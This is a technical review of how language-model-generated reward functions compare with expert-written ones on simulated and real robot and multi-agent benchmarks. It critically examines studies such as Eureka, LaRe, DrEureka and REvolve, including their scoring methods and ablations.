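LaRe's decoder learns from the episode totals how to turn the scores into a reward, rather than simply adding them up, so a badly designed score need not do much harm. If high totals come from episodes in which the orientation score is −0.41, the decoder can learn that −0.41 is better than 0. If the score is useless for predicting the total, the decoder can learn to ignore it. Because the decoder is a neural network, it can also learn to combine scores, for example by giving little reward for stillness on the floor and more when the torso is high.

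The repair has two limits. First, the decoder has to give the same reward to any two steps with the same six scores. A standing robot and one on its head can have the same scores if their torsos are equally high, so LaRe can't give the standing one a higher reward. The benchmark reward doesn't either, because it depends on torso height and not on orientation, so the fit has no error to correct. Of the six scores, orientation could most directly have added a requirement that the benchmark reward lacks, but it doesn't.

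The second limit is that none of GPT-4o's six scores measures external contact forces, which the benchmark reward penalizes. A decoder using these scores can't reproduce the penalty exactly, so the assumption behind the two propositions doesn't hold for the example that Qu and colleagues print. The penalty may be too small for this to matter much in practice.

Qu and colleagues also compared LaRe with rewards written entirely by the language model, using a method based on Eureka. LaRe did better throughout, and they suggest that a model that writes the whole reward may get the relationships between the factors wrong. The six scores show how easily that can happen. But LaRe's decoder receives the benchmark total for every episode, the same quantity used to compare the methods, while a reward written in advance has no such feedback. Eureka makes up for this by revising its rewards over several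 rounds, though the description of this baseline doesn't mention any revision.

### Ablations and later work

Qu and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of LaRe to see how much each contributes. LaRe did worse without the step that merges the five candidate functions. They also replaced the decoder with a plain sum, adding or subtracting each score depending on which sign fit the episodic totals better. This version still beat an agent trained only on the episodic total, so the scores carry useful information even without learned weights. Replacing GPT-4o with a network that learns to compress the state by itself gave much worse results.

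None of these experiments removes the stability scores while keeping the other scores. That ablation is the most important missing test of their explanation, because without it the advantage could come from any of the scores or from the decoder.

In another experiment, Qu and colleagues compared agents by distance travelled instead of the benchmark return. The cheetah received a single reward at the end of an episode, and only if it had travelled more than 500 metres. LaRe beat the other methods that split up a final reward, which suggests that the generated scores help even when the final signal is extremely crude. The experiment did not include dense rewards, so it doesn't show how LaRe compares with them.

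Later researchers have built on LaRe, and at least one group has rerun it. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) divided a task into subgoals and had a language model write scores for whichever subgoal the agent was pursuing. They compared methods on a grid task in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over four training runs, agents trained with LaRe learned faster than those given only the sparse reward but more slowly than those trained with the new method.

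On a harder task with two locked doors, LaRe finished only one of three runs, while the agent with the sparse reward finished all three. In LaRe's other two runs, the network that predicted the return produced invalid numbers. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute the failures to using one set of scores for all the subgoals. But their version of LaRe predicts the return with a recurrent network, which reads the episode in order, whereas the original decoder scores each step separately. Another method with the same kind of network failed in all three runs, so the network may have caused the failures. Their experiments had no agent trained on a dense reward, so they don't retest the claim that LaRe can beat one.

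*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* explores a related idea in multi-agent settings but doesn't repeat LaRe's experiments. It uses a language model to generate dense rewards for each agent from a description of the task and the team's goal.

### An experiment that could decide

The standing-up robot would be a good test case. Three groups of agents would use the same algorithm and the same amount of training, but different rewards. The first would use the benchmark reward. The second would use the reward from a decoder that receives only the quantities in the benchmark formula (torso height, squared torque and contact force). The third would use the reward from a decoder that also receives the stability scores, with the orientation score corrected.

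Neither of the first two groups has stability scores, so if the second beats the first, the advantage would come from learning the reward during training, perhaps because a learned reward changes as the policy improves. If the third group beats the second, the stability scores help, and Qu and colleagues are right about what makes their reward work. Even then, as long as performance is measured by the benchmark return, the result would be about how well the reward teaches the policy.

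Testing whether the benchmark reward leaves out something that matters would require measures that no reward or decoder has used. The researchers could push each trained robot and count how often it stays up, and record the mechanical energy it uses while standing. They could then compare policies from the first and third groups that have the same benchmark return. If the third group's policies recover better from a push or use less energy, the benchmark reward misses a difference that people would care about. If they don't, the extra scores only helped the robot learn to gain height.

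## How do language-model rewards compare with expert rewards on robot and multi-agent benchmarks?

LaRe's learned reward has to reproduce the benchmark's reward totals, so LaRe is a poor test of whether a language model can write a better reward than an expert. Eureka and its successors test this better because their language models work without the expert's formula and a separate task metric scores the policies.

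### Eureka's 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, and involve walking robots, a quadcopter, a robot arm and robot hands. The other 20 come from a benchmark in which a pair of five-fingered hands handles objects, for instance by passing one from one hand to the other or turning a cup by 180 degrees. The expert rewards were dense rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

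According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties.

Success rates are easy to compare across tasks, but the Isaac tasks have metrics in different units, such as speed or distance from a target. Ma and colleagues put them on one scale with

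$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{sparse}}{|\text{expert}-\text{sparse}|}$$

where "sparse" is the score of an agent trained directly on the task metric. That agent scores 0 on this scale, and the agent trained on the expert's reward scores 1.

Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the experts' rewards overall, and least on the hardest tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts are less likely to get close to the best reward on a hard task, which leaves room for a reward that is both different and better. They may be right, but a hard task also allows more ways of writing a good reward. It would help to know how strongly two experts' rewards for the same task correlate, because if that correlation were also low, Eureka's low correlations would be unremarkable.

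### Newer systems on the same tasks

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven of the Isaac tasks, with 80 candidate rewards per task for each system. The table shows normalized scores, calculated from their raw results, for rewards written by GPT-4o. A score above 1 means the GPT-4o reward outperformed the expert reward.

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged runner) | 0.85 | 1.05 |
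| Anymal (four-legged robot) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Quadcopter | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Allegro Hand | 1.98 | 2.11 |
| Shadow Hand | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| Franka Cabinet (arm opens a cabinet) | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| **Average** | **2.00** | **2.68** |
| Average without the cabinet | 1.19 | 1.34 |

On the first four tasks, the language model's rewards were close to the expert's, and Eureka lost to the expert on two of them. The language model's rewards did much better on the robot-hand tasks. The cabinet task contributes more than half of RF-Agent's total, largely because of how the scale works. On that task, the expert's reward scored 0.11 out of a maximum of 1, and training on the metric alone scored 0.04. The scale divides every score on the task by the difference, 0.07, which is no larger than the variation between training runs. RF-Agent's raw score of 0.79 is a large improvement on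 0.11, but the resulting ratio of 10.7 distorts the average.

The choice of language model mattered as much as the search method. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average fell from 2.00 to 0.63, well below the expert's, and RF-Agent's fell to 1.70.

Liu and colleagues ran their system, MLREF, against both on the same seven tasks, with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing all the rewards. They report a 25.2% improvement over the best competitor. The cabinet accounts for all of it:

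| System | Average over seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

MLREF nearly solved the cabinet task, with a raw score of 0.997, but on the other six tasks the oldest system has the highest average. The comparison with the experts is also weak, because Liu and colleagues copied the expert scores from the RF-Agent paper instead of training on the expert rewards themselves. On Ant, all three systems scored between 12.3 and 12.5 in their experiments, whereas the best score in the RF-Agent paper was 7.1 and the expert's was 6.75. Three different search methods are unlikely to have produced the same large improvement. A longer final training run could explain it, but that would have raised the expert's score too.

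On the two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues raised the budget to 512 candidates and sorted ten tasks by how well the expert's reward did. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the expert's reward on the tasks where that reward did well, while Eureka reached less than half the expert's success rate on tasks such as stacking blocks and twisting a bottle cap. All the language-model methods did well on the tasks where the expert's reward did badly. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting itself, since an expert reward that scored badly by chance would land in the second group. But it fits the Isaac results, where the biggest wins also came on a task that the expert's reward hardly solved.

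Results were similar for CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. To save compute, CARD checks a revised reward against recorded attempts before using it in a full training run. Its rewards matched or beat the experts' on 10 of 12 tasks, including 3 where they were better. So on most of the tasks, the language model saved the expert's labour but did not improve the robot's performance.

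Newer results also call for caution because recent models may have learned good rewards for these tasks from their training data. Ma and colleagues chose benchmarks that became public around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 had probably learned little about them. The expert rewards have now been online for years, and so have Eureka's, which Ma and colleagues promised to publish. That knowledge would be useful to an engineer, but it would make these tasks a poor test of how a model would do on a new one.

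### Advantages on each side

Ma and colleagues trained every policy with settings that others had tuned for the expert rewards. This favours the expert rewards, and the effect can be substantial. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, varied one training setting and one reward weight together in a simulated moon landing. They tried 100 values of each, with ten training runs for every combination. The best value of one often depended on the other, to varying degrees, so settings tuned for one reward can work less well for another.

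The task metric can favour the language model. For Ant, the metric is forward speed, so a policy gets no credit for saving effort. Hand-written rewards for running robots usually penalize effort, and under the Half Cheetah formula a slightly slower, gentler gait can earn more reward than a faster one. An agent that learned to maximize that reward would then score lower on speed alone. The language model is told to make the robot run as fast as possible, and the search keeps whichever reward produces the fastest robot. In such a comparison, the expert's reward may do worse because its designer wanted more than speed.

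The largest imbalance is in the search, because a single expert reward, used as shipped, was compared with the best of up to 400 candidates. Selection alone could let the language model win reliably even if most of its drafts were worse than the expert's reward. Suppose the quality of its drafts follows a bell curve, and the average draft is one standard deviation worse than the expert's reward. The best of 16 drafts will typically be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the expert's, and the best of 80 about 1.4.

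Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, measured how much the result depends on repeating the search. They ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, and did the same with their own system, LEARN-Opt, in which a language model also writes the metrics for choosing between rewards. Each run trained 40 candidates and produced one winner. They then trained five policies on every winner, one with the random seed from the search and four with new seeds. (The seed determines the random numbers in training, so changing it changes the luck.)

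On average over the ten runs, both systems' rewards did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten winning rewards beat the original on three tasks, including the cabinet task, but neither system found a reward that consistently beat the original on Humanoid. Some rewards did much better on the seed used in the search than on new seeds, so the search had partly selected rewards that happened to do well on that seed.

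These experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap language model, and the RF-Agent results suggest that a stronger model would have done better. The finding still matters for interpreting Eureka's scores, because Ma and colleagues reported the best reward from five searches per task. They ran new training with that reward, which guards against a lucky seed, so the reported scores should be about right for the reward they chose. But the scores don't show how good a reward an engineer should expect from running the search once.

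### Giving the expert's formula the same effort

Dierkes and colleagues tuned hand-written rewards with an optimizer, without using a language model. The optimizer kept each reward's existing terms and chose their weights, between three and seven per reward, along with training settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. It tried many combinations in short training runs and gave longer runs only to the promising ones. It judged them by a simple task objective: landing time for the moon lander, distance travelled for Ant and Humanoid, and the amount of dirt removed for a robot arm that wipes a table.

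The whole search used as much training as 80 to 133 full runs, which is close to RF-Agent's budget of 80 candidates. It gave significantly better results than the published settings in two of the four environments and competitive results in the other two. Dierkes and colleagues report the clearest benefit on Humanoid and the wiping task. So on at least some hard tasks, the expert's own reward terms can perform better than they do with the published weights and settings.

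It is unknown how much of Eureka's advantage this would remove. The Ant and Humanoid tasks in this study come from a different simulator, so the scores aren't comparable, and the gains come from tuning the training settings as well as the reward. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues ran this kind of search on the expert's formula.

On several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the expert's reward instead of GPT-4's own first drafts. On every task they tried, the result beat both the expert's original and the reward from an ordinary Eureka search, however good or bad the original had been. The expert's reward could therefore be improved, but it also contained something useful that GPT-4 did not find when it started from scratch. Ma and colleagues infer that people are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at building a reward from them.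 GPT-4 could change both the terms and the weights, though, so the gains may have come from new ideas, better tuning or both.

The imbalance also disappears if neither reward comes from a search. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on ten robot-arm tasks, including pushing, picking and inserting objects. GPT-4 writes one reward per task, and three agents train on it without any revision. The hand-written reward is treated the same way. But it rewards only distance, and the researchers wrote it themselves for the comparison, so it is much easier to beat than a reward that specialists have refined over years. They conclude that a language model can select the relevant reward terms, which is a more modest claim than that it can beat an expert.

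### Gaits, and a test on a real robot

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on movements that are hard to describe with a formula, such as a trot, a canter or a crab-like sideways crawl. In simulation they compared it only with other language-model systems, so those results don't show whether it beats an expert. ROOT had the best task performance on three of the seven tasks and the second best on the other four. Text2Reward, an early system that turns an instruction directly into reward code, beat ROOT on the crab crawl by 65% to 48% on a measure of foot contacts. When people compared pairs of videos, however, they preferred ROOT's behaviour to the pooled competitors' on the crawl and on the two other gaits they judged.

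Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred ROOT's trotting policy from simulation to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller, which plans movements from a model of the robot, and with a learned controller trained on a hand-written reward, running each seven or eight times. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm of the three and the steadiest coordination between diagonal legs. It also moved more smoothly than the manufacturer's controller, although the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving diagonal legs at exactly the same time.

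This comparison covers one gait on one robot, and the test favored ROOT. Its search specifically targeted a good-looking trot, and its prompts required reward terms for the timing of foot contacts, whereas a hand-written reward for general walking need not target any particular gait. The measures also cover the quality of the trot but not, for example, how the robot copes with a push or a slope.

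### Teams of robots

Good dense rewards are harder to write by hand for multi-agent tasks because credit must be divided among the agents, so a language model might help more there. The studies differ widely in what they compare language-model rewards with.

Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, used the dense hand-written reward supplied by the environments' developers as a baseline. They tested three tasks, each with two robots. In Gate, two four-legged robots pass through a narrow opening without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot balances a seesaw while the other climbs to a platform. In Lift, two arms raise a pot and keep it level.

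In CRAFT, a language model splits the task into stages, such as approaching the pot, gripping it and lifting it, before writing a reward for each stage. The robots carry what they learned in one stage into the next. A model that takes images and numbers as input judges whether each stage succeeded and, if not, suggests how to revise the reward. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the best three of five trials.

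| Training | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' dense reward | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards, without stages | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| Eureka, with nine candidates | 83 | 15 | 41 |
| CRAFT | 78 | 59 | 95 |

Stages and rewards both contribute to the large gap between the first row and the last. The second row isolates the reward better, and its advantage is much smaller. In Gate and Lift, the spread of the scores implies that only one of the three trials had any success. Eureka's row is stronger evidence because Eureka trained on the whole task at once, as the runs with the developers' reward did. However, Eureka had nine attempts and chose between them by success rate.

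It's also odd that the developers' dense reward failed almost completely. The agents trained on it learned only parts of the task, such as getting one robot through the gate or gripping the pot without lifting it. The reward may give too much weight to the early steps, which would be a fault in the goal it encodes. Or two robots learning at the same time may rarely reach the later steps together by chance, which would be a learning problem. The success of stages in Seesaw and Lift suggests the second explanation, because stages help the robots reach the later steps.

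On real hardware, CRAFT's policy got two four-legged robots through the gate in 13 of 20 runs, without further training. Choi and colleagues report no comparison with a hand-written reward for that test.

In *LAMARL*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had groups of robots spread out evenly inside a target shape, such as a letter of the alphabet. The hand-written reward was binary rather than dense. A robot received 1 if it was inside the shape, was not colliding and had moved to the right place relative to the unoccupied space nearby, and 0 otherwise. The language model's reward was also binary and checked nearly the same three conditions.

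With 30 simulated robots, LAMARL covered 58.4% of the target area on average, against 56.3% for the hand-written reward and 58.2% for other researchers' hand-designed controller, which used no learning. Tests on eight real robots gave a similar ranking. But in LAMARL, the language model also writes a simple policy that uses forces to pull robots into the shape and push them apart, and training encourages the robots to imitate it. The agents trained with the hand-written reward had no such policy to imitate.

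The imitation seems to matter more than the reward. Without imitation, training on the letter R took 1,360 episodes to settle instead of 720, and the robots ended up less evenly spaced. On the letters L and T, they still collided after 4,000 episodes. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of the generated reward. They report an average gain in sample efficiency of 185.9%, but this is a ratio of episodes, so training without imitation took 1.86 times as many episodes on average.

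Neither study tests credit assignment directly. Choi and colleagues give the whole team one reward, and Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each robot's own surroundings. The LaRe experiments come closer because each agent has its own learned reward.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) applies language-model reward design to cooperative agents. MLREF's language model reflects on earlier results, a step for which Liu and colleagues drew on ReMAC, a 2025 system for robots that handle objects together.

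Urgun (2026) examines in *GARDEN* whether one reward can serve a family of related team tasks. A language model reads the environment's code, the training records and the agents' behaviour, then tests draft rewards in trial runs. Urgun reports that the final reward works well, unchanged, in scenarios that the model did not have while designing it. This addresses a weakness of the other comparisons, where a reward chosen by a search on one task may be tuned to the accidents of that task. Testing on new scenarios can expose such tuning, but a reward can transfer well to them without being better than an expert's.

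### Is manual reward design becoming obsolete?

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that writing reward formulas by hand for teams of agents "is becoming obsolete". In their proposal, people state the goal in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into reward code, which it revises as the agents change. They reason that a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" keeps meaning that a weighted sum loses, that a language model can revise a reward in hours when an engineer would need days or weeks, and that people can read and check a goal written in words more easily than a list of weights.

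Su and colleagues rely mainly on Eureka, whose rewards beat expert ones on 83% of tasks, on CARD's automatic revisions, and on the success of training language models on answers that a program can check. They also cite Text2Reward's success rate of over 94% on new walking and running tasks, which is a good result but doesn't compare its rewards with an expert's. Almost all of this evidence concerns single agents. Su and colleagues acknowledge that "direct multi-agent demonstrations remain limited" and that training language models is only an analogy for training a team of robots.

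Su and colleagues propose an experiment that would answer much of this question, but they don't run it. Four groups would train on difficult team tasks, with ten runs each: one with published expert rewards, one with a language model's first draft, one with the model's revised draft, and one with rewards from automatic methods that use no language model. The last group would show how much ordinary search achieves. Su and colleagues also warn that expert rewards from old papers may be weak baselines, and they plan to have specialists check them.

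Their prediction is more modest than their title. They expect first drafts to approach expert performance in about a tenth of the design time, and revision to close the remaining gap. On that view, manual design would end because it takes too much time, even if experts' rewards are just as good. CARD's results, with ties on most tasks, fit this prediction better than Eureka's headline result does. The saving is in people's time rather than in computing. A request to a language model costs cents, but every Eureka-style revision needs another round of training, and tuning Humanoid took Dierkes and colleagues 36 to 60 hours.

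These systems also still need a good deal of manual work. Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF need a person to write the task metric. In LAMARL, people supplied a list of guiding questions and a set of ready-made functions. When Zhu and colleagues removed the functions, the share of usable outputs fell from 68.5% to 2.5%. Removing the task metric is the hardest step. Cardenoso and Caarls did this by having a language model write the metrics too. Their system performed about as well as Eureka did with a hand-written metric, but an average run of either system still produced a worse reward than the one supplied with the task.

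## Do language-model rewards capture what hand-written rewards omit?

A higher success rate doesn't show that a language model's reward covers stability, smoothness or energy use, because a robot can succeed while doing badly on all of them. A few studies assess these qualities separately. Some have people or vision models watch the robot, one runs the trained policies on real hardware, and others compare the reward with a person's ranking of behaviours.

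### Revising rewards from video

Eureka gives its language model only numbers from training, so a robot that throws a box and a robot that pushes it can look the same to it. The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues built, adds video:

1. GPT-5 receives the written instruction, the simulator's code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into between about five and ten subtasks.
2. It writes several reward functions, four per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
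3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from three attempts by each policy, together with the values of the reward terms. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes down its reasons.
5. The reward with the highest average score survives. GPT-5 can then reword one subtask, and it revises the reward code to fix the failures it described.

The search runs for five rounds. It takes 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task.

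Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with Eureka, which had the same language model, instructions and training budget. The benchmarks' own checks measured success, and GPT-4.1 graded alignment from videos.

| Reward | Arm: success | Arm: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
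|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

(The table takes the hand-written reward's humanoid scores from Lee and colleagues' chart. Their text gives 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment instead. The chart agrees with the averages of the four individual tasks, so its figures are probably the right ones.)

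The hand-written rewards do much worse on alignment, but a robot that fails the task gets a low grade whatever its style. A fairer comparison uses the seven arm tasks where the hand-written reward's policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. On those tasks, its average alignment was 0.94, against 0.92 for Eureka and 0.98 for the Reward Design Agent. Eureka's lead therefore comes entirely from the other five tasks, where the hand-written reward's policy often failed.

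In one of the seven tasks, the arm has to stand a peg upright. All three rewards produced policies that succeeded every time, but those trained on the hand-written reward scored 0.96 for alignment and those trained on Eureka's scored 0.46. When the arm had to stack cubes, the hand-written reward scored lower, at 0.79 against 0.96. So on tasks that both could solve, neither kind of reward consistently captured more of what the judge was looking for.

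### Pushing a package

The package task is the clearest case in which a video showed a problem that the success check missed. The humanoid has to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it. With the hand-written reward, the robot reached the package but never delivered it. With Eureka's reward, it passed the success check in 95% of episodes, but the video showed it throwing the package.

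The Reward Design Agent reached a success rate of 1.0 within two rounds, but its alignment score started at only 0.30 because the robot crouched and shoved the box with its upper body. GPT-5 listed placing both hands on the back of the box as a subtask and scored the robot 0.5 on it. According to GPT-5, the reward for moving the box forward had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

GPT-5 then reworded the subtask to ask for both palms flat on the box throughout. In the code, it made the reward for pushing depend on the hands:

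$$r_{\text{forward}}=\big(1-e^{-\max(v,0)}\big)\cdot\min(c_L,c_R)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the box towards the target in metres per second, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ score how close the left and right hands are to the back of the box, from 0 to 1. A robot that pushes at 0.5 m/s earns 0.35 if both hands score 0.9. If one hand's score drops to 0.1, the robot earns 0.04, however well placed the other hand is. The code applies the same condition to the reward for moving the box closer to its target.

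By the fourth round, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the hand-written reward. The improvement seems to depend on the video analysis. Across this task and one where the arm plugs in a charger, a version of Eureka that continued training from its best earlier policy averaged 0.35, and adding the video analysis raised the average to 0.82.

The instruction includes contact but doesn't mention hands. GPT-5 included a term for the hands in its first reward, presumably because people normally push boxes that way. The robot still used its chest because the term's weight was too small, as was the weight of the effort penalty in the walker benchmark. GPT-5 needed to see the robot's behaviour before it could correct the weight.

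### How far to trust the grades

GPT-4.1 is the only judge of alignment. Lee and colleagues chose it over GPT-5 to reduce bias towards GPT-5's own rewards, but both models come from OpenAI, so their judgments of what a natural push looks like may be similar. A low grade on a humanoid task also doesn't show that the benchmark's engineers forgot something, because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for those tasks themselves.

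The basketball task is another reason for caution, because the Reward Design Agent's policy had a perfect alignment of 1.00 but never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Eureka's policy scored in a third of episodes but had an alignment of 0.50. Without this task, the Reward Design Agent's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

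It's also unclear how many grades each score averages. Lee and colleagues describe 60 grades per task, each from 1 to 5, with the mean divided by 5. That method can't give a score below 0.2, but several published scores are close to zero, so they must have rescaled the grades in some other way. All 64 scores for individual tasks are multiples of 1/24, to within rounding. Six grades per task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would produce this pattern, and 60 would be very unlikely to.

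### People as judges

Using human judges avoids the problem of one model evaluating another's output. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that people can recognise good driving or natural movement but can't write down what makes it good. GPT-4 writes the rewards, and people choose between the resulting policies.

In each of seven rounds, the system trains policies on 16 new rewards. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, pick the video they prefer in each pair, and tick boxes for what the agent did well or badly. An Elo rating system, as used in chess, turns their choices into a score for each reward. GPT-4 then either changes one term of a high-scoring reward or combines terms from two of them, guided by the ticked comments.

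Hazra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. A new group of people then compared the best policy from each method, with every policy starting at 1,500 points.

| Reward | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, with human judges | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, with a hand-written metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, with human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
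| Eureka, with a hand-written metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The expert's reward came last on all three tasks. It scored just under 180 points below REvolve each time, which by the standard Elo formula means that people would choose REvolve's policy about 74% of the time. The driving result is the most convincing, because Hazra and colleagues tuned the weights of the expert's driving reward with an exhaustive search, which few comparisons do.

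REvolve led the expert's reward by 107 to 132 points when a hand-written metric replaced the human judges in its search, and the judges added another 46 to 72. So most of the improvement people saw came from GPT-4's reward terms and the search, without anyone telling the system what good movement looks like.

We can't tell from these preferences which qualities people were responding to. They might prefer a humanoid because it runs gracefully, or just because it runs faster and doesn't fall over. Hazra and colleagues also had only two training runs per method. When they retrained the driving policies in heavier traffic, REvolve's car lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average and the expert's lasted 71, while a human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect that the policy sometimes fails to see oncoming cars, which no reward can fix by itself.

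One of the published driving rewards has a comment about penalizing collisions heavily, and the code subtracts 100 points for a crash. But the last line limits the total to between −1 and 1, so a crash lowers the reward by at most two points, apart from whatever the car loses if the episode ends. Someone who looked only for a collision term would conclude that the reward covers safety.

### Safety instructions on a real robot

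In simulation, a robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a search like Eureka's will therefore tend to favour rewards without safety terms. They kept Eureka's search but added safety requirements to the task description.

The robot was a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged machine, and its task was to run forward at 2 m/s. The added text asked for steady movement with as little change between actions as possible, a torso about 0.34 metres up and level, smooth legs, and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward was

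$$r=e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot\ell\cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $g$ is 0 when the torso is level and grows as it tilts, and $\ell$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 if not. The last term shrinks when an action differs from the previous one. Apart from the speed term, every term corresponds to a phrase in the safety text. The text doesn't mention energy or torque, and the reward has no term for either.

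Ma and colleagues then put the policies on the real robot and measured its speed on a five-metre track. They also varied friction, mass and other physical properties during simulated training, a technique called domain randomization, so that the policy would cope with the differences between the simulator and the real world. Their ablations make it possible to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the randomization:

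| Reward | Domain randomization | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety text | None | 0 |
| DrEureka, with safety text | None | 1.21 |
| Hand-written | Hand-written | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, with safety text | Hand-written | 1.35 |
| DrEureka, with safety text | Written by GPT-4 | 1.66 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, and the robot couldn't walk at all without the safety text. The third and fourth rows also differ only in the reward, and their speeds are practically equal. So GPT-4's reward matched the expert's once a person had listed the important factors, and most of DrEureka's lead over the hand-written set-up came from the randomization. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-4's reward, because the hand-written set-up trained the robot for a range of speeds and Ma and colleagues tested it at only one.

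In a second task, a real robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds without dropping it, and the prompt included both requirements. DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the hand-written set-up. But they held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the policy from the hand-written set-up held it for the full 20 seconds every time. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians without dropping it, but Ma and colleagues could not have identified that policy before the real-world tests.

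### Energy and smoothness

The evidence on energy use is more limited. Ma and colleagues report torques from the real robot's hip joints, but they compare two kinds of domain randomization under the same reward, so the readings don't show whether a language model's reward saves energy.

The comparison also depends on which hand-written reward is used. The simple benchmark formulas leave out posture and smoothness, but rewards for real walking robots usually include them. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) gives a typical nine-term reward, with penalties for tilt, wrong torso height, bouncing, torque and changes between successive actions. DrEureka's reward includes a joint-limit term that this one lacks, but has no torque penalty.

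That torque penalty is tiny, though. Its weight is 0.00001, so a robot with 12 joints that each apply 20 newton-metres would lose about 0.0007 points per step, while following the commanded speed earns up to 1.5. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, reports that designers commonly keep energy penalties small so that they don't interfere with learning to walk, and that the penalties then do little to reduce excessive torque. So experts know about energy use and include it in their rewards, but usually give it too little weight to have much effect.

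Language models also write smoothness terms, but these can be wrong. *RoboMoRe* (2025), a system that designs a robot's body and its reward together, includes a reward for a one-legged hopping robot with a smoothness penalty. According to the code comment, the term penalizes large differences between consecutive actions, but the code adds up the differences between neighbouring joints within a single action. It therefore gives no penalty when all three joints switch together between full forward and full backward torque at every step, yet penalizes joints that hold steady at different torques.

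Whether a prompt mentions a factor makes a large difference to whether the reward includes it. DrEureka's reward includes every factor in its safety text, and GPT-4o wrote scores for stability and torque after Qu and colleagues' prompt for the standing-up robot asked for safe control and low torque. When the prompt doesn't mention a factor, the result varies. GPT-5 required the humanoid to use its hands, and GPT-4 gave Eureka's running humanoid an effort penalty that nobody had requested, but the four-legged robot's reward has no energy term. A factor that is included may still have the wrong formula, as in RoboMoRe, or too little weight, as with GPT-5's hand requirement.

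### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All of these tests train a policy first, so a poor result could be the learning algorithm's fault. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a test that needs no new training for each reward. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, the reward ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

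$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

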